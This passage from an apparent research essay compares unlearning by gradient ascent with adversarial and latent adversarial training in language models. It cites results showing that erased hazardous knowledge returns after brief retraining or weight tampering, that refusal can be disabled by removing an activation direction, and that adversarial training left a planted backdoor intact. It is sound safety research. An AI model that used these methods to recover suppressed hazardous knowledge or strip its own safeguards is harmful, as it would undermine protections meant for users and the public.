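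Chen and colleagues explain why an edit's location affects whether it survives retraining. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input activation, so training on retained texts can hardly change a weight whose input is inactive on those texts. An edit to such a weight will survive that training even if the fact is still encoded elsewhere, so resistance to retraining can make the fact seem more thoroughly erased than it is.

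A model can also regain little in relearning because it is damaged. This happened to some unlearned models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which no longer worked properly on anything. Models with large changes on the target texts and small ones elsewhere regained 27 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous knowledge. Without a check on general ability, a damaged model would look like the best example of erasure.

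### Comparing the distances directly

The obvious test of premise 4 would start from one model and produce three others: one after GA on a single form of each fact, one after GA on many paraphrases, and one retrained without the facts. It would then compare their distances from the original at equal forgetting. Because GA overshoots, it would make sense to scale each unlearning change down linearly until it just meets the forgetting threshold. If the argument is right, the paraphrase run will need a larger change than the single-form run, and erasure will need a larger change than either.

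No published study seems to have made this comparison. Chen's team measured distance for gradient ascent, but did not vary the form of the questions or report the retrained model's distance. Yoon's group varied the sentence structure of the forget questions, but their result is about behaviour rather than distance.

Deeb and Roger also varied the format of the forget texts. GradDiff did best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple choice and the loss covered only the answer tokens. RMU did better than GradDiff when the forget texts were only related to the tested facts. They suggest that forgetting generalises more with RMU. In a separate test, restricting GradDiff's loss to the year in each sentence made no significant difference, so the surrounding words were apparently not the reason the fact stayed recoverable. Again, they did not measure how far the weights moved.

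The retrained model would be the hardest of the three to interpret. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. Two training runs from different random starts can therefore end with weights that are far apart even if they learn the same facts. The retraining would have to start from the original model's initial weights, and the comparison would need a control retrained with the facts included but the data in a different order. If the control ended up just as far from the original, the distance would not be evidence of forgetting.

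Even then, the retrained model would give only an upper limit on the change needed to erase the facts, because a closer model without them might exist. A first experiment would be cleaner with facts taught by fine-tuning, since the model from before the fine-tuning gives a much tighter limit. Researchers could then keep training the model after it learns the facts and test whether erasing them takes a larger change as the model builds on them.

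The paraphrase comparison avoids these difficulties and would need only ordinary unlearning runs. In the linear picture, breaking ten forms with a gradient overlap of 0.3 takes a change 1.64 times as large as breaking one. If the measured ratio were close to 1, covering more forms would take almost no additional change, and the size of the change needed for erasure could no longer explain why GA on a single form leaves the others usable.

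## Does adversarial training produce the same kind of patch?

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, such as a photo with tiny pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Like gradient ascent, it often fixes the cases it trains on and leaves similar ones broken. If both methods are narrow because training finds the smallest change that works, the cheapest-perturbation argument applies beyond unlearning. There is little evidence that they share this cause, and the best-known failures in image classifiers have a different one.

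Each round of adversarial training has two steps. An inner search looks for a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that raises the model's loss as much as possible. An outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write this as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\bigr),$$

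where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss, $y_i$ is the right answer for input $x_i$, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. For images, $\Delta$ usually limits how far any pixel can move.

In practice, both methods impose a finite number of constraints, since each update uses only the available examples. By the nested-set inequality, withstanding a sample of the changes in the set $\Delta$ never requires a larger weight change than withstanding all of them, so adversarial training could also end in a narrow solution.

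But adversarial training searches for new examples after each update, using the new weights, so it may find a weakness that the update missed. Gradient ascent, by contrast, uses the same sentence about Stephen King throughout. However, the adversarial search is limited to $\Delta$, and "When was Stephen King born?" is not a small change to "Stephen King was born in 1947".

Adversarial training also usually supplies a correct answer, whereas gradient ascent specifies only what the model should not say. Some versions for language models do both. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use an outer update that minimises

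$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x + \delta),$$

where $y$ is a harmful response to the prompt $x$ and the search alters the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The first term is gradient ascent on the harmful response, and the second is ordinary training on a refusal.

### A classifier that weakened the search

The fastest inner search computes the gradient once and treats the loss as linear around the input. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) shows that training against this search can reach a low training loss in two very different ways. The model can become robust to every change in $\Delta$, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the linear estimate is wrong and the search returns weak examples.

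They tested an image classifier, Inception v3, that an earlier team had trained on single-step attacks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The table gives the percentage of images that this model and a standard version misclassified.

| Test | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| The single-step search used in training | 69.6 | 26.6 |
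| The same search from a random nearby point | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| A two-step search | 86.3 | 58.3 |

The second model's error rate was only 4.6 percentage points higher under the training attack than on unaltered images. A slightly different search brought back most of the errors.

Two further measurements suggest that adversarial training made the single-step search itself worse. The table alone is not enough to establish this, because a model that had merely learned to resist the training examples could produce the same results. On the standard model, the single-step search reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step search found, but on the adversarially trained model it reached only 7%. Examples built against the adversarially trained model were also less effective against other, undefended models.

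Gradient ascent can't fail in this way, because its forget texts, such as "Stephen King was born in 1947", don't change with the weights. Tramèr and colleagues gave adversarial training some of the same protection by adding examples built against other, fixed models. The highest error rate on attacks transferred from models not used in training then fell from 40.8% to about 34%. They attribute most of the improvement to generating examples independently of the model being trained, and little to the greater variety of examples. The new classifiers were still about as vulnerable as before to stronger attacks that used the classifiers' own gradients.

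The protection in this case was therefore narrow because the inner search was weak. This is not evidence that the narrow solution required a smaller weight change than the robust one.

### Sudden overfitting to one attack

Wong and colleagues studied a more abrupt failure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They trained two networks on single-step searches, which started from the unaltered image for the first network and from a random point within $\Delta$ for the second. Both labelled about 85% of ordinary images correctly. Against a much stronger search, the first network's accuracy fell to 0.00% and the second's to 44.01%.

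In the first result, called catastrophic overfitting, a fairly robust network loses all its robustness within a couple of epochs, even on its own training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training data. In one of its runs, accuracy against the training attack jumped around epoch 13 while accuracy against a stronger attack collapsed. The same happened with a second kind of single-step attack. *SORA* (2026) still treats the problem as a known limitation of the basic single-step method.

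Wong and colleagues suggest an explanation close to the idea of a form-specific solution. Starting from an unaltered image, the single-step search moves each pixel value by the full allowed amount or leaves it alone. Training includes no intermediate changes, so the network may learn to withstand only those exact changes. In support of this, the changes that defeated an overfitted network contained more intermediate values than those that defeated a network that had not overfitted.

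*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the other explanation, that the network makes its gradient useless to the search. Both could be true, but a short search is not enough to cause the failure, because the randomised search also computes only one gradient. The randomised search differs by covering more of $\Delta$. In a test on handwritten digits, an older randomised method that restricted the starting points gave an average robust accuracy of 35%, and results varied hugely between runs. Drawing the starting points from the whole of $\Delta$ and taking a full-sized step raised the average to 86%. Yoon's group found something similar in unlearning: varying the sentence structure of the forget questions made forgetting depend less on stock phrases.

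The broader defence appeared first, and the narrow one then replaced it. We would expect the opposite order if training found the narrow defence because it required a smaller change. Stopping the first network before the collapse preserved a robust accuracy of 38.86%, although its accuracy on ordinary images was then only 71.14%. The networks also learned the task and the defence together, so there was no finished model to stay close to.

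### Wrappers around an intact ability

Ordinary fine-tuning of small language models fits the argument more closely. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained a transformer to count letters in artificial strings. In one setting, the letter to count was *a* in nearly all of its counting examples. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every fine-tuning example right by counting *a* as before and adding one.

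It seems to have done roughly that. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count *a* and damaged its ability to count *b*. A linear classifier could still read the number of *a*'s from the network's intermediate activations. Jain and colleagues call the added computation a wrapper, and they often found it in the second half of the network.

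This wrapper has most of the properties that premise 3 describes. It involves few neurons, is nearer the output than the input, and fails on strings that break the pattern. But the pruning experiment shows only that a small change can undo the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might have changed many other weights.

The wrapper was small partly because of how the researchers trained the model. They fine-tuned it at learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. In a second model, whose counting procedure they had built in directly, attention shifted away from the old letter only when they used the higher of these rates and removed the shortcut from the data. Low learning rates similarly help to explain why rounding can undo unlearning.

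They also fine-tuned story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. Two of their three procedures didn't suppress twists very well. At the higher learning rate, 44% and 31% of the stories still had one, compared with 12% for a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. The third procedure did reach 12%, which makes it the fairest comparison:

| Steps of retraining on twists | Twists after suppression | Twists in the control |
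|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at first, but the one that had learned about twists recovered faster. Fine-tuning had evidently left it with something useful, though this could be general knowledge of story structure rather than an intact ability to write twists.

These experiments did not include an inner search, so they don't show that adversarial training also builds wrappers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that adversarial training failed to remove a behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had planted in a language model. A wrapper could explain this failure, but so could a search that never came close to the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

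### Searching the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the search inside the model. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the network up to some layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. For a prompt $x$ with a wanted answer $y$ and an unwanted answer $\tilde y$, the version that Sheshadri and colleagues propose alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\bigr),$$

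$$\min_\theta\; L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\bigr).$$

The first step finds a small change to the activations that makes the unwanted answer likely. The second trains the model to give the wanted answer in spite of that change. In unlearning, the second step can instead use the usual forget loss. (PERMU also alters activations, but at random and not by a search.)

LAT might get past an output-side patch. If the activations still contain the answer and only the late layers suppress it, a small change to those activations could bring it out again, so training would have to change something deeper. One altered activation might also represent many wordings that nobody has written down. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuitry behind the unwanted behaviour.

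But stronger suppression would also satisfy the training objective. Suppose the answer's logit is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector. Changing $h$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can raise this logit by at most $\epsilon\|w\|$. If $\|w\| = 2$ and $\epsilon = 3$, the largest possible increase is 6. The model could withstand the search by lowering the logit by another 6, without removing the answer from $h$.

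They tested LAT on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using biology papers as the text to unlearn. They call the basic method gradient ascent, but it combines training on retained texts with the loss $-\log(1-p)$, which Guo, Syed and colleagues also used on the basketball facts. The scores are accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

| Stage | Without LAT | With LAT |
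|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| After unlearning | 37.4% | 26.9% |
| After brief retraining on two forget texts | 63.0% | 55.4% |

The second row tests carry-over to a new format, because the model unlearned from papers and then answered multiple-choice questions. It kept about a third of its above-chance accuracy without LAT, but only about 5% with it. The model also scored slightly higher on a test of general ability with LAT, so extra damage doesn't seem to explain the difference. However, there is no measure of how thoroughly each model forgot the papers themselves, so LAT may have suppressed the material more strongly in both formats without carrying over any better.

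The evidence for a deeper change is weaker. Retraining on two texts restored about 80% of the accuracy that unlearning with LAT had removed. The 7.6-point advantage that remained comes from three runs, with standard errors of 1.5 and 3.8 points. Across all of Sheshadri and colleagues' biology and cybersecurity comparisons, retraining closed an average of 75% of the gap without LAT and 60% with it. They say the results support their hypothesis but do not yet confirm it.

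### Later tests of latent adversarial training

Later comparisons found less benefit. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that scored 70% on the biology questions. They then tried to restore the knowledge by tampering with the weights or activations in several ways, and recorded the highest score.

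| Method | After unlearning | After the most effective tampering |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 67% |

Accuracy rose by 31 points for RMU and 32 points for RMU with LAT, so LAT's search made no visible difference to how much accuracy returned. The GradDiff model regained almost all of its lost accuracy, even though unlearning had left it barely able to write fluent text.

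*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking with and without LAT on 6.9-billion-parameter models. Circuit breaking trains low-rank adapters to push the activations on forget texts away from their original directions. The two versions performed about equally well overall, although LAT helped against some adversarial prompts. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid both.

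They also had an unusually good control: models pretrained from scratch on data filtered to remove texts on hazardous biology. Training on Wikipedia taught these models nothing about the subject, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant papers. Unlearning with LAT still leaves models far less ignorant than these. This doesn't show that LAT made only a small change, though. Its inner search took just four steps per update, so a more thorough search might have forced a deeper change.

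In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2-7B-chat's activations on harmful and harmless requests. After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, up from 54% in the original model. Adversarial training on the input embeddings gave 49%. They had expected LAT to spread the difference over many directions, which would have made refusal harder to disable.

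They then disabled the main refusal direction in each model. The LAT model still refused 17% of requests, the original 20% and the embedding-trained one 38%. The first two figures are too close to separate, but they give no sign that LAT made refusal more robust to this. Layer 14 of 32 remained the most effective place to intervene in all three models, so LAT had not moved refusal to a different depth either. (A compact pattern in the activations can still come from a large change to the weights.)

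### New wordings

The clearest parallel with gradient ascent comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested small alterations separately from new wordings. They counted how often Llama-3-8B gave a harmful response to 100 harmful requests under different attacks. One attack used many random variations of a prompt. Another used natural-sounding prompts that a second language model generated to fit the harmful response.

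| Training | Random variations | New natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% |
| LAT | 0% | 94% |
| Search over input embeddings | 0% | 88% |
| Varied natural prompts, no search | 88% | 23% |
| Varied natural prompts and search | 0% | 32% |

The inner searches gave full protection against random variations but hardly any against new wordings, while training on varied wordings did the opposite. An inner search evidently can't make up for a lack of variety in the prompts, presumably because new wordings lie outside the small region it covers.

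Robustness to new prompts (100% minus the failure rate) rose steadily from 46% to 78% as the number of distinct training prompts per harmful behaviour rose from 1 to 16. The linear picture predicts this, since carry-over to an unlisted wording grows with the number of listed ones. But the gain depended on using prompts that reliably produced the harmful response. Sixteen prompts that rarely did so gave only 39% robustness, less than a single effective prompt. All these figures may overstate robustness, because the training and test prompts came from the same kind of generator.

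The protection was also too broad, because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a test of such refusals, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 66% to 44% after LAT, and to 46% after training on varied prompts with search. GradDiff had the same combination of faults in the Challenger experiment.

So adversarial training can be as tied to wording as gradient ascent, and more varied training texts help in both cases. This supports the idea that narrow constraints give narrow results. It doesn't show that the narrow solution was the smallest change to the weights, because Hu and colleagues did not report how far each method moved them or how much the prompts' gradients overlapped.

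### Small by which measure?

None of these studies compares the length of a narrow change with that of a broader one. The neuron count in the letter-counting experiment is the best evidence that a narrow change was small. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that low-rank updates can replace full training of the weights when making language-model classifiers more robust. But a low-rank change can be long, and here low rank goes with better protection, so low rank alone can't explain why protection is narrow.

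Shankar and colleagues cite an evaluation by Łucki and colleagues, which found that unlearning is about as fragile as safety fine-tuning and that both mainly hide knowledge. But similar fragility is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because the ImageNet classifier was also fragile, and its main problem was that a search had stopped working.

One could combine the two methods by searching for altered versions of the forget texts. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) does something close to this. It found that unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of forgotten examples more often than retrained models did, and that including altered examples in unlearning reduced the difference. Ruling out every such alteration would be as hard as achieving perfect adversarial robustness.

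Another question in the paper is whether adversarial training could make later unlearning harder, since it teaches a model to treat an example and its altered versions alike. Under the linear picture, it might help instead, because if training makes the gradients of an example and its neighbours overlap more, gradient ascent on the example should also suppress the neighbours. Measuring gradient overlap before and after adversarial training, and then applying unlearning to both models, would show which prediction is right.
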